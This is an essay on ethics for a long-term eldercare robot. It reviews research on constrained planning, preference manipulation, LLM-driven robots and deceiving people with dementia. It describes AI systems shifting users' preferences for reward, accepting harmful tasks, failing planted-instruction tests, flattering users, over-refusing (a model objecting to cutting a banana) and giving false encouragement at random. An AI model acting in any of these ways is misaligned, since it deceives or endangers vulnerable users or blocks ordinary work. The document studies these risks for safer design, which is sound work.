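*V*(π) is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ is a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or violates. One version of ρ rules out any policy that could lead to a forbidden state. Another allows only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state, so a developer might record what a good nurse does. A third, based on prima facie duties, assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and requires the expected total penalty to stay below a tolerance. Ruth's cap has this form, with a penalty of 1 per overridden refusal and a tolerance of 5 a week.

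Following the principle usually reduces task value. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the price of morality and measure it as the largest difference in value across all states. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, explain that an average could hide a few states in which the loss is severe. For Ruth, such a state might be a week in which she badly needs to move after an illness but has used up her five prompts by Tuesday.

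Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car with three routes. Forbidding dangerous speeds reduced the task value by between 15% and 20%. When the car had to follow duties instead, the loss on the first route fell from 16% to 8% as the tolerance rose from 3 to 9. Copying an exemplar who avoided highways and crowded places reduced the task value by 94% on one route.

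They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car to break a speed rule at most once per trip on average. Using the moral constraint, the experts took 24 minutes on average, and all their policies met the requirements. When they adjusted the rewards instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of the policies were too slow or broke the rule too often. Seven people is a small group, but the result supports keeping the constraint separate. Every policy that used the constraint also used the full one violation allowed, just as Ruth's robot uses up its prompts on Sunday.

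The usual alternative is an ethical governor, a type of guardrail. Svegliato and colleagues call it myopic because it evaluates only the present step. It would approve all 1,040 prompts unless someone programmed it to count them.

Baum and colleagues also want explicit constraints, but to protect people from a robot that plans too far ahead rather than not far enough. In their example, a hospital robot has enough charge to resuscitate a patient, but not to reach the charging station afterwards. If other emergencies are likely, the plan with the best expected result may be to leave the patient and recharge. They think most people would find this intolerable and would stop trusting the robot.

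A tolerance on the expected total limits only the average. A robot that overrode no refusals one week and ten the next would satisfy an average limit of five. A safer design would include the count of overridden refusals in the state and forbid any state in which that count reaches six.

### How much next year counts

With a daily discount factor of 0.99, an effect tomorrow has 99% of the weight of the same effect today, but an effect a year away has only about 2.6% (0.99^365).

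| Daily discount factor | Weight after 30 days | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 2.6% | About 0.000001% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 69% | 16% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 96% | 83% |

Suppose the robot makes Ruth's tea every day, which gains 1 point a day because it is quicker and she likes it. After a year she has forgotten how to make it herself, which subtracts 10 points a day from then on. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for 10 × 0.026, or about a quarter of the gain, so the robot makes the tea. With a factor of 0.999, the loss counts for nearly seven times the gain, so the robot lets her make it. Ruth's independence is worth the same number of points in both cases, and the only difference is the discount factor, which an engineer may have chosen to make the program run faster.

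The developer has good reasons to discount future outcomes a little, since predictions about Ruth in five years are unreliable and she may not live that long. But her discomfort at 85 will matter as much as her discomfort at 81, so the developer should represent this uncertainty in the probabilities and keep the discount small.

Discounting can also weaken a moral constraint. Svegliato and colleagues define the total penalty without a discount, but the version their software solves discounts future actions when counting how often the robot performs each one. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a robot that overrode 20 refusals a week forever would have a discounted total of only about 286, so it would never reach a lifetime tolerance of 300. Its actual total after five years would be 5,200. Restarting the count each week avoids the problem.

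### When moral theories disagree

The constraint assumes that someone has already chosen the moral principle. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that considers several moral theories, which stakeholders can rank or leave tied. The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

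The planner lists the possible endings of each policy. An ending counts against a policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy could have ended better and people could have expected that other policy to do better. A bad result from a reasonable risk therefore doesn't count against the policy. The planner then adds up the probabilities of the endings that count against each policy. Kolker and colleagues call this total the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

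One test case for the planner is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. New supplies will arrive in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla would have a 10% chance. If their welfare is ranked equally, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, and the plan's non-acceptability is 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing doesn't change the plan but raises its non-acceptability to 0.237. If Carla's welfare is ranked strictly first, the planner has Hal wait, and the non-acceptability is 0.

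Hal will very probably die, so that 0 shows only that the ranking overrides every objection on his behalf. A family that ranked Ruth's safety strictly above her privacy could get the same reassuring 0 for putting a camera in every room.

Tied theories create a different problem. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of a fall this year if the robot accepts her refusals, and a 6% chance if it prompts her again. On a simple count, accepting scores 0.10, because only the endings with a fall count against it. Prompting scores 1, because someone who thinks refusals are binding can object however the year ends. The robot therefore accepts the refusals, which seems right, but it would do the same if the danger were a stroke, because the method doesn't account for how serious an objection is.

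Kolker and colleagues also limit the cost the robot may incur for moral reasons before it reaches its goal. Otherwise it might keep doing good deeds and never finish its task. The experiment had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the computation took less than a tenth of a second. But they expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems. A nurse could therefore use it to examine one difficult decision, but not to plan five years of care.

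### Constraints and promises

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compared five simulated agents in a rescue setting rather than a care setting. One agent had no moral constraints, and the other four had different moral rules. Each had to collect one assigned victim before a deadline, on a grid with four other victims and several hazardous areas that it was supposed to avoid. All five faced the same 1,000 random scenarios.

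| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Avoids hazards | Checks that it can still reach its assigned victim | Assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

In these runs, crossing a hazard took no extra time, so avoiding hazards lowered performance by about 19 percentage points. When each hazardous square took five extra units of time, the amoral agent fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3% and the dutiful agent's 81.2%. A constraint can therefore seem to have no effect on performance, or even to improve it, because violations happen to slow the agent in the test. Developers should test a care robot's constraints in conditions where breaking them would improve its performance.

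Two agents avoided hazards and made extra rescues, and the check on the assigned victim made the largest difference between them. The dutiful agent also rescued more people overall, 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36. Ruth's robot could use a similar check. If it has promised to sit with her at four, it should take on another job at half past three only if it can be back in time. The experiment provides little evidence about years of care, though, because each mission was short and no victim could refuse rescue. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the rules for these missions, so a care robot would need new ones.

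### Skills and dependence

When a robot does too much, people lose skills they no longer practise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system unsure of what someone wants should protect that person's empowerment, meaning how much their own actions can still affect what happens to them. A developer could turn this into a limit on help. For example, if Ruth made her own breakfast six days a week before the robot came, the plan must leave her to make it herself at least four days a week, though the robot could still lay out the bowl.

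Such a limit can't separate the effects of help from those of disease. If Ruth makes breakfast less often in the third year, she may be out of practice, or her dementia may have progressed, in which case pushing her to try harder would be cruel. The limit also can't show whether she would rather spend her energy on the garden. It should therefore restrict only help that the robot offers without being asked, so that the robot still makes breakfast whenever she asks.

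Ruth could keep all her skills and still become dependent on the robot, feeling unable to get through an evening without it. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) suggests how this might develop with a chatbot. The user starts to share things that she would once have told friends, the system adapts to her, and she grows impatient with people, who take more effort. This is only a theory, and it concerns chatbots, but a care robot that will listen to the same story any number of times could plausibly have the same effect.

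One possible constraint uses Ruth's contact with people in the months before the robot arrived as a baseline. If her calls and visits fall well below it, the robot no longer starts chats with her and offers to ring someone instead. It should still answer whenever she speaks to it, because withdrawing its company would punish her for being lonely. The count can't show whether a visit was warm, or whether calls have fallen because her closest friend has died. Nor can it distinguish dependence on the robot from fondness for it, since either could lead to three hours of chat a day.

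### Preferences the robot has changed

A robot can also change what a person wants. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people were randomly assigned to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the chatbot group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

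Most of this gap arose because talking to a person made people more willing to do so again. Beforehand, about 68% of the chatbot group had already preferred an AI, as had about 62% of those who talked to a person. But in a separate 28-day trial with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans towards AI when the talk became personal. This suggests that regular conversations with people may matter more for Ruth than strict limits on the robot.

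*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a planner might cause such changes without anyone intending it. The paper extends the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can alter. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it makes him love them, so each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so a system that maximises his satisfaction will change his preferences.

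Ruth's robot could face the same incentive if she would eventually get used to something she now dislikes, such as being watched. A longer planning horizon strengthens this incentive because the robot has more time to benefit from the change. But with a short horizon, the robot misses slow harms, as with the tea. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes the problem.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. This question resembles the dispute about earlier and later wishes in dementia, except that here the robot may have caused the change in preferences. Five of the answers would affect Ruth as follows.

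| What the robot aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy her preferences at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Satisfy the preferences she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfy the preferences she started with | She can't change her mind |
| Satisfy her at each moment, but only if her preferences develop as they would have without it | It can't help her to change for the better, and may do almost nothing |
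| Do only what every possible version of her would prefer to its doing nothing | One version that objects is enough to block a plan |

All eight either encourage unwanted influence or make the robot too cautious to be useful. But Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

Kanwal and Tran propose allowing some influence but limiting it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the planned policy with those under a baseline policy, and cap both the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose the baseline is a robot that only gives reminders, and the measure is the share of evenings on which Ruth would rather talk to the robot than ring a friend. If a chattier robot widens the gap by 2 percentage points a month, the gap reaches 24 points after a year and the monthly gaps add up to 156. The sum would pass a cap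 of 100 in the tenth month.

Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the size of the gap but not how fast it grows, although they describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. A cap of 20 points would let the whole shift happen in the first week. A developer who wants gradual change should limit how much the gap can grow from one month to the next.

The baseline is harder to establish, because no one can observe how Ruth's preferences would have developed with a plainer robot. The developer would have to estimate this from other people's preferences, while dementia was changing hers anyway. The formula also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a robot that helped Ruth to enjoy walking again would use up the same budget as one that put her off her friends. Kanwal and Tran separately suggest asking whether, at the end, the person endorses the whole course of events. But if Ruth had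 come to prefer the robot to her friends, she might well approve of that change.

These limits can also conflict. Suppose Ruth will make breakfast four days a week only if the robot prompts her twice after she refuses. That takes eight repeat prompts, and she has allowed five. Svegliato and colleagues call this system unrealizable, because no policy satisfies its constraints, and say the developer should then reconsider it. Kolker and colleagues' planner would instead return the least objectionable plan. Before the robot is installed, it is more useful to get no plan, because someone then has to ask Ruth which limit to relax. She would probably give up the breakfast target, which was meant for her benefit.

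## Robots that run on language models

A developer can write Ruth's limit of five repeat prompts a week into a plan, but nobody can list everything she might say or every good reply. Newer robots therefore often use a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By predicting text, it can hold a conversation, work out what someone wants and write a plan. The Korean doll Hyodol uses such a model only to talk, but other robots also use one to decide how to move.

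### From a request to a movement

Google DeepMind's robots use two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that talks to people, observes the room and plans tasks lasting several minutes. A second model turns each step into motor commands. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the reasoning model takes in text, images, video and sound but produces only text. The company released a newer movement model in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as more dexterous and reliable.

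Suppose Ruth says, "My mouth's so dry." The reasoning model might treat this as a request for water and plan to find a glass, fill it and bring it to her. But thirst can be a sign of high blood sugar, so a well-designed robot would also record the remark for the nurse.

SayCan is an earlier method for choosing between a robot's possible actions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language model estimates how likely each action is to suit the request. The robot multiplies this estimate by its chance of completing the action, then picks the action with the highest result. If bringing water scores 0.5 for suitability and 0.9 for feasibility, and bringing tea scores 0.7 and 0.2, the robot brings water (0.45 against 0.14). The calculation does not account for whether an action is right, so if Ruth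 asks for a second dose, fetching the pill box could easily score highest.

### Training, instructions and constitutions

Developers can influence a model's behaviour through training. In one method, people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In another, called constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers train it on the results.

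After training, a developer can add instructions to the start of each conversation, such as "Call her Ruth" or "Don't mention tablets in front of visitors". These are easy to write and change, but they are only part of the text that shapes the model's response, so the model may not follow them every time. A separate program therefore needs to enforce rules that matter for safety.

A robot constitution is a longer set of such instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used Google's models to write constitutions from pictures of ordinary rooms. One model generated a way to make a scene dangerous, such as adding a small child, and an image generator changed the picture. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. To improve a rule, a model generated a case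 in which following it would go wrong, amended the rule and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's law against injuring people could prevent life-saving surgery, so the amended version required the robot to minimise harm.

The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges. In the "reversed" condition, the team told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

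| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement is in the reversed condition. Under normal conditions, the best constitution in the table adds only about four percentage points, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question. The results are therefore better evidence that a constitution protects against a corrupted model than that it improves a good one.

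The highest-scoring constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, but Ruth's family would be unlikely to read one this long. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower on average.

Generated rules can also be too literal. In a live trial, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution had a rule to protect fragile items. Another constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action. That would be a good rule for washing, but taken literally it would stop the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, who can't consent. ALMI's first fall rule has the same fault. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting conflicts between rules to future work.

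### Tests of recent models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of ASIMOV, built from American hospital reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot tells her. The model must identify which injury is likely, how severe it would be and whether the robot's action reduces the risk.

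GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the top models scored only 74% when judging the effect of an action. They were also less accurate with video than with text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. In another test, models had to point to objects in a picture while respecting a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it could lift. They broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model may therefore identify pills as a poisoning risk to a child and still choose a poor response.

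Answering questions about danger is different from controlling a robot arm. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, describes text-only tests as a useful but limited guide. It adds that resetting a simulation does not show that a robot could recover from a mistake in the real world.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested models that controlled a tabletop robotic arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The tasks covered five kinds of risk, each of which could arise in Ruth's flat.

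| The robot must | Example from the test | Similar case with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | Put a phone in water | Bring a second dose |
| Correct an unsafe plan | Move a cup when a laptop is in the way | Carry hot tea around her, not over her lap |
| React to a surprise | A cat jumps into the basket where a dumbbell is going | She steps into its path |
| Ignore planted instructions | A note says to put a power bank in water | An advertisement tells readers to double a dose |
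| Remember earlier events | Someone asks for a pan that has been heating | She took the tablet at eight |

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 4 Argon; and Grok 4.7. They caused harm, or a clear risk of it, in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs. These were among the leading models of autumn 2026, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a safe robot.

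Zhu and colleagues then added three checks by a separate model. The first reviews the request, the second each action, and the third any step that can't be undone, such as pouring or letting go of an object. Each check gives a safety score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything at or below a threshold. The checks reduced harm for every model, and four models caused no harm on the physical robot. But there were only 13 physical tasks. If each ran once, a robot that caused harm in 20% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in any of the 13.

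The action check also uses only the last five actions. By noon, a tablet that Ruth took at eight would probably be missing from that history. A care robot's check should therefore always include the medicine record before the robot hands over a tablet.

Some of the models became too cautious when people were near the physical robot. Google's models can also detect someone entering the robot's working area and stop, though Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping makes sense in a factory, but a care robot has to work close to people. Parada describes a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. For a care robot, asking for help would often be better than stopping beside someone who needs assistance.

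A request that sounds ordinary can also be harmful. Azeem and colleagues gave harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023. Each accepted between one (Microsoft's Copilot) and ten (HuggingChat). All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. Two rejected "sexual predation" but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes, which suggests that they reacted more to the name of the offence than to the act.

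The same study found that language models discriminated. When asked what expression a robot should show, GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose it for "old" and "elderly" people. When choosing someone to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always picked a non-disabled person, even if the other person's disability was irrelevant to cooking. These models are now old, but the tests are still worth repeating, because a robot could pass a test about knives and hot pans and still tidy Ruth's walking frame into a corner or look sad whenever she came in.

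Respess and colleagues argue that a care robot's language model should run locally and offline, with encryption, to protect private conversations. But Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, which are suited to running locally, generally understood danger less well than large ones. Longer reasoning improved their scores, although Ruth can't wait long for an answer if she is falling. If Ruth has agreed, a developer could keep private conversation on the robot and send only a brief description of an emergency to a larger model.

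### Guessing about medicines

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it sometimes produces a made-up answer, called a hallucination. Sermanet and colleagues list hallucinations among the recognised weaknesses of the models that now control robots.

Even a well-informed model could mislead Ruth in this way. Suppose she asks 100 questions about her medicines and the model can answer 90 correctly. If it guesses wrongly on five of the rest and says it doesn't know the other five, she hears five wrong answers. She can't tell which answers are guesses when the robot gives them all in the same confident voice.

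The robot should answer questions about medicines from the nurse's current list and approved leaflets. If Ruth asks whether she can take a tablet with grapefruit juice and the answer isn't there, the robot should say it doesn't know and offer to ring the pharmacist. If she asks whether she has already taken today's tablet, the robot has to check its record, because medical knowledge can't answer that question. It should tell her if the record is incomplete.

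### When Ruth asks for her parents

In the fifth year, Ruth asks the robot when her parents are coming. They died decades ago. The robot could tell her that, ask what her mother was like, or say her parents will come tomorrow.

Telling Ruth the truth about her parents treats her as someone entitled to know about her own life. Dreiman's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* presents this as Kant's view that deceiving someone uses her merely as a means. Honesty also protects trust, since a robot that lies about her parents might also lie about her tablets. But if Ruth has forgotten that her parents died, the answer may come as terrible news, and if she asked twice a day, the robot would break that news 730 times a year.

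Dreiman imagines Sam, who is 85, has dementia and asks a care robot when his mother will visit. The truth has made him depressed and angry before, and he might accuse the robot of lying. Dreiman thinks the robot could be justified in deceiving Sam with a comforting answer, because the question has little effect on his care and the truth would do more harm than good. He would allow deception only as a last resort, after the robot has tried to avoid the question or change the subject. He rules it out for anyone who is mentally sharp, and for everyone when the decision is important, such as whether to have surgery.

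A kind lie can still cause trouble. Ruth may refuse lunch or stand at the door in the cold to wait for her parents. If Miriam then tells her the truth, Ruth has to cope with both the news and the discovery that the robot misled her. And if a company programs its robots to tell the same lie, they might tell it to thousands of people, some of whom would have hated it.

An evasive answer such as "You're thinking about them today. What was your mother like?" avoids both the bad news and the false promise. It may also lead her to say why she asked; she could be lonely, frightened or in pain. Evasion is not fully honest, because it leaves her mistaken belief in place. But Dreiman defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and the robot didn't cause this one. "What shall we cook for them?" would be worse because it encourages her to expect them.

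Evasion is also safer when the robot has misjudged the person. In Dreiman's other example, Sally, who is 85 and "as sharp as a tack", jokingly asks when her mother is coming. A lie would insult her, but a question about her mother would let her laugh and explain. A robot can't reliably tell from one sentence whether it is talking to Sam or Sally, so it should begin with a reply that suits both.

If Ruth insists, "Are they dead?", avoiding the question would start to look like contempt. The robot should not deny that they are. It could answer gently and stay with her, or offer to ring Miriam at once if hearing the truth from a machine would be too distressing. This keeps the ban on deception, but on some evenings a lie would have comforted her better. A human carer who lies can at least watch how Ruth takes it, change course and answer for the decision later.

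Someone should ask Ruth in the first year what she would want to hear. If she says she would prefer a comforting lie, that is the best argument for relaxing the ban. Even then, the family should decide whether a person could comfort her instead.

### False encouragement

Deception can also look like kindness. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts whether it is acceptable to deceive an older adult who gets frustrated while learning to sort pills, in order to keep them practising. For comparison, participants also considered whether to let a frustrated child win at Connect Four. The lay people gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to five ethical theories and could say they were uncertain.

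The researchers asked about minor and serious difficulties. In the minor case, the adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the serious case, the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. The table gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the two scenarios if people were equally willing to deceive in both. Probabilities below 0.05 count as significant.

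| Basis for the answers | Minor difficulties | Serious difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Lay opinion | 0.0553 | Below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When the difficulties were serious, lay opinion and four of the five theories were significantly stricter about deceiving the older adult than the younger person. That is sensible, because someone falsely praised for sorting pills badly could be poisoned by taking them. But the results don't show how many people rejected any deception. The scenarios also differ in the person's age and the danger, so the survey can't show which one mattered. The expert sample was also small, and the care-ethics result for minor difficulties would result if only six experts answered differently for the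 two scenarios, all in the same direction.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues used the answers to design a program for Nao, the robot the Andersons had used. Someone first chooses an ethical theory or lay opinion. The robot then classifies the user's performance as acceptable or poor and their mood as calm or frustrated, and finds the matching survey case. It chooses at random between telling the truth and giving false encouragement, with probabilities taken from the survey. In the team's example, an older adult makes a mistake and the robot performs a happy gesture as though the answer were right.

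The random choice is a serious flaw. If 30% of respondents accepted deception in a particular case and the robot used that figure directly, it would deceive the same person about three times in ten, although no respondent had recommended that. When people disagree, the robot should ask the user or a carer instead of choosing at random. At the time of writing, the team had not tested the design with people.

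The robot also seldom needs to choose between truth and encouragement. It could say, "Six of these are right. Let's look at Tuesday again." This is accurate and may keep someone practising just as well as false praise would.

Flattery is a milder form of false encouragement, and training on people's preferences may promote it, because people often like replies that agree with them. If Ruth says she never misses a tablet, a flattering robot would congratulate her. An honest one might say that she took most of them this month and ask what happened on the other mornings. Developers should test for flattery with false statements, including some that a lonely person would badly want confirmed.

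### Being spoken to for years

Respess and colleagues piloted Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot designed for conversation and emotional support, at North Carolina State University. The older adults and family care partners who met it cared most about compatibility and the quality of the interaction. Nearly everyone interviewed thought such a robot could be a valuable companion for lonely older people, and one called it an "emotional support robot". But many worried about patronising or infantilising language. The pilot had only 20 participants and no long period of use, so it shows what people hope for and fear more than how they would feel after a year.

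Babyish speech is hard to prevent with a list of banned words, because a robot can avoid "good girl" and still praise an 85-year-old for finishing her soup. Someone with dementia may still need short sentences and one question at a time. "Would you like tea?" is simple without being childish. "Shall we have our tea now?" may sound like something said to a small child. Reviewers should read whole conversations, preferably with older people, and check whether the robot's tone changes when it learns the user's age or diagnosis.

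Respess and colleagues also worry that a robot with expressive gestures and an emotional voice will mislead people by displaying human traits. Ruth may know that the robot is a machine and still be fond of it, as people are of boats and old cars. But by the fifth year, she might believe that it suffers when she leaves the room. If it says "I was lonely without you", as Hyodol's early script more or less did, she may stay at home to spare its feelings. The robot can be warm without claiming feelings that give her a duty towards it. "It's good to have you back" comes close to claiming such feelings, and a developer should ask users with dementia what they take it to mean.

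Memory strengthens attachment, because a companion that remembers the name of Ruth's sister seems to know Ruth. But the model can't take in every past conversation at once. Google's reasoning model has a limit of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 English words. If Ruth and the robot exchanged 3,000 words a day, they would reach that limit in about a month, even without pictures or instructions. To remember more, the robot needs a separate store of notes from which it can retrieve what seems relevant.

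Mistakes in those notes can affect the robot's behavior for years. If Ruth complains after one bad visit and the robot writes "dislikes seeing Miriam", it may stop suggesting that they talk. Like the entry for her bedroom ban, the note should keep her own words, but it should expire unless later evidence confirms it. Ruth should be able to hear what the robot has stored and delete it, and Miriam shouldn't be able to read what her mother told the robot in confidence just because she manages the account.

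The robot must also sometimes hold back what it remembers. If Ruth tells the story of her wedding for the fortieth time, saying "You've told me that" would be true but unkind, and the robot can ask about the dress instead. It usually has no reason to correct her if she gets her sister's name wrong, but it must correct her if she says she hasn't taken her tablet and the record shows that she has.

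## Testing before use and finding harm over years

A robot talks all day, so a reviewer who reads a month of its conversations can tell whether it talks down to people. Other ethical faults are much harder to find before the robot goes into homes. Some appear only in a rare combination of events, like a fall followed by a fire. Others are small effects that do harm only after a year or two. The people who test a robot may also be unlike those who will live with it. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026) point out in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* that many studies leave out people with mild cognitive impairment, dementia or late-onset psychosis.

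### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 independent tests and the robot passes them all. If the chance of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 30,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

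If Ruth's robot makes 50 decisions a day, it will make 91,250 in five years, and the perfect test result would still be compatible with up to about nine expected failures in that time. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure, the developer would need about 274,000 tests without a failure, as many as the decisions the robot would make in 15 years.

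Even these figures are optimistic. If a language model wrote all 30,000 tests as variations on a few dozen refusals, the tests aren't independent. Reviewers may also miss failures. If they notice only half, finding no failures in the tests is compatible with about 18 failures in five years.

The tests must also resemble real use. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a paper on self-driving cars, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) define the failure rate by weighting each situation by how often it arises in operation. Suppose 99% of the robot's decisions are routine and it gets 1 in 100,000 of these wrong. The other 1% are difficult, such as responding to a refusal when Ruth is confused, and it gets 1 in 100 of those wrong. It will make about two mistakes a year. If her dementia progresses and difficult decisions rise to 3%, it will make nearly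 six with the same software. A developer who tested only routine decisions would have a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes in 30,000 tests.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a robot much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of these would make almost no difference to Ruth. But a company with 10,000 robots could expect the same fault to cause about two failures a year, and if those failures were fatal overdoses, the fault would be worth fixing first.

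### Scenario tests

Testing should start with invented situations, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Testers can find ideas in Leineweber and colleagues' review of the ethics of social robots, which lists 60 broad ethical aspects and divides them into 141 narrower ones. Pairs of similar scenarios are especially useful. For example, Ruth might refuse the same pill in both scenarios, but in the first she explains that it upsets her stomach, and in the second she is sweating and confused. If the robot responds the same way to both, it has a fault, whatever that response is.

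Formal verification, language-model benchmarks and the Andersons' comparison with ethicists can all add evidence at this stage, but the developer can't tell from any of them when to stop testing. Zhao and colleagues note that testers could cover every item on a list of scenarios and still not know how often the system would fail in use.

The project should stop, at least for a time, if the robot does something in testing that it must never do, such as hiding a tablet in food. It should also stop if nurses and older people can't agree on what the robot should have done in a scenario. More tests won't help in that case, because nobody can say what counts as a pass.

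### Simulating consequences

Developers can also simulate what would happen after each possible action. The roboticist Alan Winfield put such a simulation inside the robot and called it a consequence engine. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot and a person both approaching a hole. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the danger to both of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.

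| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide, and nobody falls in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, causing a minor collision to prevent a serious fall.

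The team tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and another, which couldn't detect the hole, played the person. The simulation ran about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half-second, so each run could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions. In these tests, the robot with the engine scored the actions with a weighted sum that included danger and closeness to its goal. It deflected the other e-puck from the hole every time.

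The team then added a second "person" heading for the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that over 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one, noticed the other and turned back. Winfield had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, because he thinks ethicists should write such rules. A care robot could behave in the same way if Ruth called from the bedroom while a pan was smoking in the kitchen. The developer could reduce the problem by having the robot finish what it has started unless the other task is clearly more urgent. The team found the fault by running the robots repeatedly, and reading the original rule would probably not have revealed it.

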